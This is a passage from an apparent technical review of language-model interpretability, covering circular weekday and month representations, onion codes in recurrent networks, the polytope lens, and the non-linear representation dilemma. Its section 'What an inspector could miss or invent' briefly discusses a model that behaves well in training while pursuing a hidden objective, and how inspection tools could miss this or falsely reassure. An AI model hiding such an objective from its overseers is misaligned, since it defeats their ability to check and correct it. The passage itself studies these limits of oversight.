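| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 small has both circles but does no better than guessing on the calendar problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models can solve the calendar problems but fail at the same sums in abstract form, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

For the causal intervention, they took the activation vector at the word for the day and reduced it to its five main components. They fitted a linear map from these components to the day's position on a circle, then replaced that position with a different day's. They set everything else in the vector to its average over all the prompts, so the circle was the only remaining source of information about the day at that point. If the model relies on the circle, its answer should change to fit the new day.

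Across 294 weekday and 1,584 month experiments, changing only the circle in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the new day or month. It usually worked better than replacing the five components. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

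The circle from the clustering also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the fitted circle raised the new answer above the old one by an average of 2.58 logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. That makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one. The circle from the clustering raised it by 2.01 logits, which makes it about 7 times as likely. In layer 6, without refitting, the fitted circle had practically no effect, but the circle from the clustering still gave 2.32 logits. This is encouraging for the clustering, because the SAE had learned from ordinary text and not from these prompts.

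These interventions show that the plane contains the information about the day that the model needs. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the plane as a circle, since moving the point from Monday to Tuesday would also switch off a Monday detector and switch on a Tuesday one. In one of two further experiments on this question, Engels and colleagues moved the point over a grid covering the inside of the circle and the area out to twice its radius. Mistral 7B's answer depended on the angle, as one would expect if the angle stands for the day, but seven detectors that compare directions could produce the same pattern.

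The other experiment tested continuity. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lay towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" lay towards Wednesday, as Olah's test for a continuous curve requires. This supports a continuous scale of time, but not decisively, because adding a strong Tuesday feature to a faint Wednesday feature would also produce a point between the two days.

How the models calculate the answer is less clear. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, near the end of the model, the day and the duration, taken separately, explained 81.9% of the variation in the activation vectors on the weekday task. Adding a circle for the correct answer raised this to 91.2%. Engels and colleagues took this as a hint that the model might add by rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method in a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. That model also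 has a circle of months, but to find six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with a general addition mechanism in base 10, then converts 14 to February. There, the circle seems to represent months, with the addition done elsewhere.

### Linear without being one-dimensional

Engels and colleagues set off the argument about the word "linear" with a 2024 paper first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Olah admitted that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, did not separate one-dimensionality from the rules for adding and scaling. The published title of the Engels paper ends in "One-Dimensionally Linear".

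Even when features can have more than one dimension, the rules for scaling and adding limit their shapes. If a stronger feature is the same vector made longer, all the points on a ray from zero share one meaning, and only a change of angle can change it. A model that placed the numbers 1 to 7 at increasing distances along one line from zero would break this rule, because a faint 6 would be the same vector as a strong 3. It could instead place them on a circle around zero, using the angle for the number and the length for the strength. Features can also be added without confusion if their shapes are nearly at right angles to each other, though Olah notes that this is not strictly necessary.

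The distinction also explains why so many experiments seemed to support the one-direction claim. A probe for "Tuesday" or a steering vector that adds it picks out a single ray, and works whether or not that ray is part of a larger shape. Olah describes a multi-dimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them special.

This narrows the disagreement with the view that every instance has its own direction, because both sides accept that Tuesday has one. They disagree about whether the seven named days are the basic units or just the seven points on the circle that have common English names.

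### A sum of shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the general form of this view and call it an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a shape, such as a circle, and $m_i$ is the point on it that corresponds to the current input. The function $f_i$ places the shape in activation space. $S$ is the set of features active on this input, which is small compared with the set of all features.

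The linear representation hypothesis is a special case. Suppose that every $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray that starts at zero and runs in the direction $a_i$. A distance $z_i \geq 0$ then fixes a point on it, so $f_i(m_i) = z_i a_i$, and the sum becomes

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i a_i = Az$$

where the $a_i$ are the columns of $A$. For the weekday circle, $f_i$ instead turns an angle $\theta$ into $\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v$, with $u$ and $v$ two directions at right angles. If $w$ is the direction for "this text is in French", a Tuesday in a text that is French to strength 0.8 becomes $0.62u + 0.78v + 0.8w$.

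A defender of the one-direction claim could correctly describe this as a sum of three directions too, and Engels and colleagues accept that sums of one-dimensional features can represent any multi-dimensional one. But this description omits the constraint that the squares of 0.62 and 0.78 have to add up to 1. The French coefficient can change while the other two stay the same, but those two can only change together, and neither means anything alone.

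Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces a model can fit rises exponentially with the width of its layers. In their guaranteed minimum, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the number of dimensions per feature, so two-dimensional features have a quarter of the exponent of one-dimensional ones. If the true limit is close to this minimum, training should strongly favor features with few dimensions. This is uncertain because the proof leaves a wide gap between the minimum and the maximum.

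Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a case in which they can state precisely what success would mean for an SAE, but they do not claim that real networks obey it. They write that even the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that the structures in real models are smooth in the strict mathematical sense.

People who accept the formula still disagree about what the unit is. A circle is a one-dimensional curve that lies in a two-dimensional plane. Engels and colleagues treat the flat subspace, here the plane, as the unit, and treat which points occur within it as a statistical question. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) focus more on the curve in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, as does the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes curves and surfaces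 as a network's data structures, comparable to lists and tables in ordinary software.

The argument for treating the curve as the feature is that most of the plane has no meaning. The plane's centre does not represent a day, and a straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to it. Goodfire reports that such shortcuts can garble a model's output. The argument for treating the whole subspace as the feature is that it is simpler to find and use. A later layer can read a plane with a linear map whatever curve lies inside it, and whether two features interfere depends largely on the angle between their subspaces. The grid experiment with Mistral 7B also slightly favours the subspace, because the model's answers still depended on angle at points well off the circle. Interpreting a feature's values requires the curve, but the subspace may be enough for removing the feature.

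### The arrangement that superposition does not explain

Superposition gives one reason why two features' directions may not be at right angles, which is that there isn't room for all of them to be. The particular angles should then be more or less accidental. Jake Mendel argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that the weekday circle contradicts this. For Mendel, the remarkable thing is that the seven directions are in weekday order, not that they are similar or share a plane.

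The argument is about what it would take to explain an activation space to someone else. Suppose a perfect SAE produced a list of 100 million features, each with an accurate description, and the list was sent with a note that the exact directions don't matter as long as they are almost at right angles. The recipient could build a copy in which the same features fire on the same inputs, but the days of the week would lose their order. Sending the SAE's table of directions as well would fix this, but Mendel replies that a huge table of numbers is no more of an explanation than the network's weights.

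Mendel suspects that this kind of structure is everywhere. Researchers noticed the circles because a circle fits on a flat plot, and because earlier work on small networks had led them to look for circles in modular arithmetic. Two-dimensional maps of SAE directions also show rich patterns, with related features close together, whereas superposition alone would predict a random scatter. Engels and colleagues found few such shapes in their search, which is evidence against Mendel's view, though their method could easily have missed shapes that need more than two or three dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues later found smooth shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. Because little else varied in their prompts, the result shows that graded concepts often form such shapes, but not how much of the activation space the shapes account for.

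A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum, where Mendel's Apollo Research essay also appeared, agreed with most of it but thought one concession undermined its argument. Mendel had allowed that a more sophisticated believer in superposition might also supply the correlations between features. The reviewer said the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves.

The objection depends on which correlations one means. If each of the seven day features fired only on its own day, and all were equally common, every pair would have the same correlation, so the correlations would contain no information about the order of the days. That information has to come either from features that respond a little to neighbouring days or from which words occur together in a longer stretch of text.

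### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from the company that words keep. They start with word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, the quantity that matters is approximately

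$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

This is zero for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive for words that occur together more often than that. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the models learn the leading eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

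We now assume that the value for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same value as June and August. We write $c_k$ for the value at an interval of $k$ months. Since December is next to January, $c_{11}=c_1$, $c_{10}=c_2$ and so on. The twelve-by-twelve table is then a circulant matrix, which means that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

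To see that a cosine wave is an eigenvector, give month $j$ the value $\cos(2\pi j/12)$ and multiply by the matrix. The result for month $i$ is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{11} c_k\cos\frac{2\pi(i+k)}{12} = \Big(\sum_{k=0}^{11} c_k\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}\Big)\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

The step uses the rule for the cosine of a sum. That rule also produces sine terms, but they cancel in pairs because $c_k = c_{12-k}$. So the matrix returns the same wave, multiplied by the constant in the large brackets. The same calculation for a sine wave gives the same constant. Together, the two waves give month $i$ the coordinates $(\cos 30^\circ i, \sin 30^\circ i)$, up to a common factor, so the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle.

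Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors. If, for example, a month's similarity to itself is 1 and similarity halves with each month of separation, down to 0.016 at six months, the eigenvalue is 1.98 for the waves with one cycle a year, 0.98 for those with two, 0.61 for those with three, and less for the rest. A constant list of numbers has the largest eigenvalue, 2.95, but it shifts all the months equally and so doesn't affect their arrangement. Among the waves, those with one cycle a year have the largest eigenvalue whenever similarity falls steadily with the interval, so a plot of the two main components shows a circle.

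In this example, the plane of the circle contains only 44% of the variation among the months. The rest consists of faster waves in other dimensions, which bend the circle up and down. Karkada and colleagues identify these waves with the "ripples" that researchers had seen in three-dimensional plots. For historical years, which don't form a cycle, the same reasoning predicts an open curve with slower and faster waves. A sum of enough of these waves approximates a straight line, which explains why a linear probe can read the year from the curve fairly accurately.

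The predictions fitted text-embedding models, the internal activations of large language models, and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues then took the table for 25,000 words, deleted every entry that linked one month with another, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Surprisingly, the months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order.

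They attribute this to the many words whose use varies with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so these words can supply the order of the months. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the mathematical model, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly moves the leading eigenvectors.

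*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof from intervals on a line or circle to other kinds of symmetry. If the statistics stay the same under a group of transformations, that group determines the waves and therefore the shape. Shifting the calendar by a month gives the circle again. Rotating a sphere gives waves on a sphere, which the paper uses to explain why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

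This is close to the supplement to superposition Mendel was asking for, at least for concepts with a natural order. It replaces part of the table of directions with a rule that a person can state in one sentence. But Karkada and colleagues point out that their proofs apply to embeddings with one vector per word, whereas a language model adjusts its vectors to the context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, and the theory does not explain how.

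### Distance along the curve

If a curve represents a concept, we can ask whether distances on it mean anything. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as dates and the number of days between them. They first assume that each value corresponds to exactly one direction, and that small changes in either go with small changes in the other. The shape formed by these directions therefore has the same connections as the concept, so a cycle of dates must form a closed loop. They also assume that, for values close together, the cosine similarity of their directions is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$.

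The main theorem follows from a short calculation. Two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 satisfy $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$. For a small distance $d$, the cosine is approximately $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, where $g'(0)$ is a negative number, so

$$\lVert u-v\rVert \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$$

Every small step along the curve is therefore the same multiple of the corresponding step in the concept, so the total length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the path through the concept. Straight-line distance is not proportional in this way. Measured along a weekday circle of radius 1, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is (2.69 against 0.90), but in a straight line it is only 2.2 times as far.

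Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colours in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small. For dates, the length along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. The fit for colours was weaker. The years were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years lay further apart. Using a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up more than four times as much of the curve as the one from 1900 to 1910.

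They chose the logarithmic scale after the even one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than the result for dates. They also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few dimensions first. They warn that their length measurements can be badly wrong if noise creates a shortcut between distant parts of a curve.

The uneven spacing of the years seems to conflict with the assumption that only the interval between them matters, which would space them evenly. The two theories also disagree about the shape of co-occurrence near an interval of zero. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve described real co-occurrence well, and such a curve has a sharp peak at zero, whereas Modell and colleagues' theory requires a smooth top. With a sharp peak, halving the interval divides the distance between two points by only about 1.4, so the measured length of the curve through the points grows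 without limit as the steps get finer. Keeping only the slowest waves removes the sharp peak. This may partly explain why the distances came out right only in a few dimensions, although Modell and colleagues suspect that similarity in the models depends on more than the number of days between two dates.

Both papers discuss why the curves bend into more dimensions than they seem to need. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bends are useful because they let a later layer read more complicated patterns in one step. A linear reading of a flat weekday circle can only rise and fall once around the week. With a threshold, it can pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but it cannot pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together. If the curve also bends through other dimensions, a linear reading can pick out those three days. Modell and colleagues also found that the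 circles of days and months in Mistral 7B, which look flat in the plots by Engels and colleagues, weave through a third dimension. Olah had warned that what looks like noise beyond the first few components might be essential to the geometry.

Karkada and colleagues get the same ripples from the statistics of text alone. The ripples appear in their word embedding models even though these have no later layers that could read anything from the curve. A language model might still use the extra dimensions, but neither the circle nor its ripples are evidence that it does.

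## The view that some representations are not linear at all

A circular representation of the weekdays needs two dimensions, but a later layer can read it from a fixed plane, and a longer vector means the same day more strongly. Some researchers argue that networks also use codes that no fixed direction or plane can capture, because a vector's meaning depends on its length or on what else the network is storing. The clearest example comes from small recurrent networks. The evidence from large transformers is much more limited, and the usual tests arguably could not settle the question.

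### A sequence stored by magnitude

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, its state, after each token. This state has to hold all the information the network retains about the sequence. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common recurrent design, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, the network received each token it had just produced as its next input, and this feedback proved very important.

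The solution they found in the smallest networks is easiest to see with three tokens. Suppose A, B and C have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the network writes the first token at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence B, C, B then gives the state

$$1\,(0,1,0) + 0.1\,(0,0,1) + 0.01\,(0,1,0) = (0,\ 1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The largest entry belongs to B, so the first token is B. Subtracting B at scale 1 leaves (0, 0.01, 0.1). The largest entry now belongs to C, so the second token is C. Subtracting C at scale 0.1 leaves (0, 0.01, 0), so the third token is B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer before it can read the next. The network uses the feedback to identify which token to subtract.

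No fixed direction can separate sequences whose third token is B from those whose third token is A. Such a direction would have to give every sequence ending in B a higher reading than any ending in A. Ranking B-B-B above B-B-A requires a higher reading for B than for A, but ranking A-A-B above B-B-A requires the opposite, because the first two tokens count for far more than the third. Extra dimensions don't help, as long as each step in the sequence shrinks every entry of the state by the same factor.

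The scales can be much closer together than in this example. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model by hand in which each token had 0.4 times the scale of the one before. All the later tokens together weigh at most 0.67 times as much as the current one, so the current one always dominates. This holds for any factor below 0.5 and any sequence length, until numerical precision runs out. All five copies of the toy model reached perfect accuracy.

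### Which interventions worked

Csordás and colleagues considered two other hypotheses before the onion hypothesis. The first was that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. To test it, they froze a trained network and learned a rotation of its state, together with an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from the state of a different sequence. If the hypothesis is right, the network should repeat the original sequence with the tokens changed at exactly those positions. The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens.

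For the onion hypothesis, they changed the token at position $j$ by adding a vector to the state $h$:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are learned vectors for the two tokens. The scale $s_j$ has one number for each entry of the state, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The learned factor $\gamma$ sets how fast the scale shrinks from one position to the next.

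| Entries in the state | Network repeats the sequence | Swap one subspace per token | Swap one subspace per pair | Change a scaled token vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated nearly every sequence correctly. Even so, swapping subspaces in them almost never worked, while changing a scaled token vector usually did. When Csordás and colleagues removed the learned decay from the formula, accuracy at size 64 fell to 21%.

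The subspace method might have failed only because it works badly on small networks. A control experiment tested this using networks of the same sizes trained without feedback, which rules out peeling. One of these networks, with a 64-entry state, still solved the task, and swapping subspaces for pairs of tokens worked 95% of the time. The method can therefore find subspaces in a state this small if they exist.

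A linear probe recovered 1% of whole sequences from the final state of the 64-entry networks, and a small nonlinear network that produced all the tokens at once recovered 4%. A new GRU recovered 98% with feedback and 25% without it. So the state contains the entire sequence, but a decoder has to extract the tokens in order.

Networks probably use the onion code because they lack room for separate directions. Storing 30 tokens at nine positions would take 270 separate directions, whereas an onion needs only 30. The behavior of the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state, fits this explanation. In the largest network, the gates shut abruptly and at different times for different entries of the state, which reserves some entries for each position. In the 64-entry network, they all shut gradually together, so each new token is stored at a smaller scale than the one before.

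An intervention can succeed even if the network uses a different code from the one the researcher assumed. As the last column of the table shows, changing a scaled token vector works well in the largest networks too, although these have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the formula, which allows a different decay for each entry, can imitate gates that shut one after another.

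### Shrinking and turning

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion account on non-random sequences. They used a 128-unit recurrent network that could repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, sound by sound. Each sound's contribution to the network's state shrank with its position in the word, as in the onion account. But the contribution's direction also changed with position. For the same sound, the directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

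They therefore proposed a spiral, in which each position shrinks and rotates the vector for a sound. When they changed one sound to turn a real word into an invented one, the spiral formula produced the right word 72% of the time and the onion formula 63%. Swapping subspaces worked at most 17% of the time. The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility does not explain its success. However, the result comes from a single trained network.

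The rotation suggests that onions and subspaces may be two ends of a range. If the vector for a sound rotated by a right angle at every step, each position would have its own subspace, as in the largest GRUs. Momeni and colleagues propose to test whether the angle grows as networks get larger. They also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in human auditory cortex and found that the response changed less between consecutive sounds later in a word. This is consistent with a magnitude code but does not show that the brain reads it, and there were too few recordings to test for rotation.

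### Has anyone found this in a large transformer?

So far, nobody has shown an onion code in a large transformer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they know of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation carries a variable with a causal role. Geiger also worked on the GRU study, so he does not doubt that such codes exist. Lee and colleagues list onion representations only for GRUs, but they list another kind of nonlinear code for the token "an" in the final layer of GPT-2 Large. Momeni and colleagues point to a polar code for syntax in language models, in which distance and angle carry different information, but polar coordinates still fit into a fixed subspace.

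Transformers probably have fewer onions, because they keep an activation vector for every token they have read and don't have to fit a whole sequence into one vector. Another reason is that onions suit recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but not accessing an arbitrary item, as Csordás and colleagues point out.

Large language models, however, store very many features in a fairly small residual stream, and similar pressure seems to have produced onion representations in the GRUs. The GRUs also learned these representations using 16-bit numbers, a precision common in large models. Most causal studies of language models have looked only at linear representations, so the lack of nonlinear examples is weaker evidence than it seems. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent models, seem a more natural place to look, but Csordás and colleagues did not test them.

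### Meaning that belongs to regions

The onion is a special solution to a memory task. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that a direction has the same meaning everywhere: networks contain thresholds.

Suppose two ReLU neurons read the same feature direction, and the activation vector has strength $x$ along it. The first neuron outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, and the second outputs $x-1$ when $x$ is above 1. Both output 0 otherwise. A later neuron adds twice the first output and subtracts three times the second. The total is 0 for negative $x$, $2x$ between 0 and 1, and $3-x$ above 1. As the feature gets stronger, the total rises and then falls. It is linear in $x$ within each of the three ranges, but its slope changes at 0 and 1.

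In a space with many dimensions, the threshold of each first-layer neuron is a flat boundary. These boundaries cut the space into flat-faced regions called polytopes, which later layers divide further. Within each polytope, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. Black and colleagues label each polytope with a list of ones and zeros that shows which neurons are on, such as 00, 10 and 11 in the example above. Polytopes on either side of a boundary usually differ in only one neuron, so their maps tend to be similar. Black and colleagues propose treating a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps as the feature.

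Black and colleagues saw the effect in the image classifier InceptionV1. When they multiplied one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar by a large enough number, the network classified the picture as a cheetah, although the direction of the activations in that layer had not changed.

One of the three predictions they tested was that small regions of activation space should have a single meaning even when directions don't. They grouped nearby activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 models, and most groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA. Groups based only on the lists of ones and zeros also made sense. But in GPT-2 small, the directions found by a standard factorisation method had largely consistent meanings across many polytopes too. The test therefore supports regions as possible units without showing that directions fail.

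The second prediction was that networks place more boundaries between things they need to tell apart. In InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network.

The evidence for the third prediction was weaker. If boundaries mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, the classification should change where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries between zero and a typical activation vector. But when they made the vector longer than usual, the classification often changed where there were few boundaries. They concluded that the boundaries mark only the inner limit of a direction's usual meaning.

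The polytope view is exactly correct for a network built from ReLU layers, but that exactness makes it unwieldy because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It also gives up the idea of a direction that means the same thing everywhere. Grouping activation vectors puts each one into a single group, so a Tuesday in a French text would need a different group from a Tuesday in an English text, whereas a sum of features can reuse the features for the day and the language. Black and colleagues acknowledged these drawbacks and were unsure whether the benefits justified them. They also left open how to handle attention, which multiplies activations from different tokens, and the smooth activation functions that many language models use instead of ReLU.

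Most later work instead used SAEs to look for sparse sets of directions. Black and colleagues had expected such a set to be necessary but not sufficient, because different combinations of features push different neurons over their thresholds. As a compromise, they proposed looking for sparse sets of features in the lists of ones and zeros.

### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why allowing nonlinear tools, the obvious response if some representations are nonlinear, can make an analysis worthless.

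The argument concerns causal abstraction, a standard way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the input is two pairs of symbols, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. A plausible algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches, then compares this with the right pair. To test it, a researcher looks for where the network stores "the left pair matches", replaces the value there with one from a run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

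Networks rarely store such a variable in one neuron, so the researcher first learns an alignment map. This is an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher changes those coordinates, applies the inverse map, and lets the network continue. Most studies use a rotation as the map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function.

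Suppose the network receives the pairs "circle, circle" and "star, moon". One pair matches and the other doesn't, so the right answer is no. With no limit on the alignment map, the test can succeed as follows:

1. Different inputs give different activation vectors, so a complicated enough map can work out from the vector which symbols the network received.
2. The map itself computes whether the left pair matches and puts the result in one coordinate. It keeps the identity of the input in the others.
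3. The researcher changes the first coordinate to "the left pair differs". The coordinates now describe a combination that no real input produces.
4. Because no real input produces it, the inverse map is free to send this combination to any unused activation vector, including one for which the rest of the network answers yes. That is the answer the algorithm requires, since both pairs now count as different.

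The test succeeds even though the network may never have compared the left pair by itself. The same method works for any other algorithm that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues prove this under five assumptions: the possible inputs can be numbered, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still produce every output, the network has enough neurons to fit the algorithm, and the network solves the task. They consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, although the second and third can fail in some models.

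### Experiments on untrained networks

The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on real networks. For the task with two pairs, they used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. With rotations, the network matched the algorithm well in the first layers and much worse in the third, which seems to show where the network stores the variable. With a nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variable was stored. A nonlinear map also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

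The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed variable was the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already solve the task.

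For the task with two pairs, the nonlinear maps all failed to match the network to one algorithm, which begins by copying the first symbol. Accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the maps' limited size, since the network's activations do seem to contain the symbol.

Their dilemma is that linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find any variable in any network. They know of no principled way to choose how much to restrict the maps. On the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, so they were inclined to trust linear maps there, though they say they cannot formally justify this.

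### Replies, and a problem for linear maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. In their view, a network carries out every matching algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's outputs. But such a match explains little unless it predicts what the network will do on new inputs.

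In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a map trained on sentences with one set of names passed the ordinary test on new sentences with the same names, but mostly failed on sentences with different names. Holding back some of the data is therefore not enough. The new inputs have to differ in a way that would expose a map that has merely memorised its examples.

Another possible reply is to allow only linear maps, since the proof depends on complicated ones, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. Its example is a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no connection to anything later in the model. Another direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose the neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the verb direction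 is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The activation vector is then (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman".

A rotation can pick out the diagonal between these two directions. Copying the diagonal part from the "woman" sentence to the "man" sentence adds 2 to both values and gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb's number, although the neuron that records gender does nothing. *Parasite Features* also reports such false variables in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

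### What an inspector could miss or invent

Searching a network for hidden computation can therefore produce both false negatives and false positives. If a learned search stored its list of candidate actions in an onion code, an inspector using the probes that failed on the 64-entry GRUs might conclude that there was no list, even though the network could reproduce it almost perfectly. A more powerful alignment map doesn't solve the problem, because it could also "find" a search algorithm in a network with random weights.

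An unrestricted map can just as easily give false reassurance. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a network that behaves well throughout training while pursuing an objective of its own. On the training inputs, a harmless algorithm gives the same outputs as the network's real one, so an unrestricted map could match the network to the harmless algorithm perfectly. Geiger and colleagues propose testing the match on new kinds of input, but the inspector may not have the inputs that would reveal the difference, such as evidence that training is over.

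Csordás and colleagues tested a specific formula on recurrent networks, which is a more modest approach than searching through all nonlinear maps. They noticed the gates closing gradually, wrote down a formula with a few adjustable numbers for each entry of the state, and compared the results with networks that could not use an onion representation. Momeni and colleagues then found a different formula that worked better with fewer adjustable numbers. Because a specific formula can fail, its success is informative, but somebody has to think of it first. This was fairly easy for the GRUs, whose gates showed how the scale changed from one token to the next, but transformers have no such gates.

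## Whether the curves are used by the model or produced by the analysis

Most of the circles and curves in language models first appeared in plots made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. PCA has a known tendency to draw an arch or a wave when the data have any smooth order, whatever produced that order. Also, if the prompts differ only in the date, little else can vary in the activations, and if neighbouring dates have similar activation vectors, the points will form some kind of curve. A curve in a plot could therefore be something the model uses or an unused by-product of similarity between neighbours.

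### Arches from ordered data

If every step of a walk through a space with thousands of dimensions is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the path has only corners and no smooth bends. For a long walk, the first principal component is $\cos(\pi t)$ and the second is $\cos(2\pi t)$, apart from scale, where $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The plot looks trustworthy because it contains most of the variance. According to a reader's comment on *the purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, the first component of a random walk tends to hold at least $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the variance, however many steps or dimensions there are. In this example, the second component holds another 15%.

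Statisticians call such arches horseshoes. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses one that multidimensional scaling produced from the 2005 voting records of the US House of Representatives. Multidimensional scaling is a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between items. The paper shows that a horseshoe appears when the items have a hidden order but only the distances between close neighbours are informative. Two representatives who disagree on nearly everything are already about as far apart as the measure allows, so a pair further apart in the hidden order would have almost the same distance.

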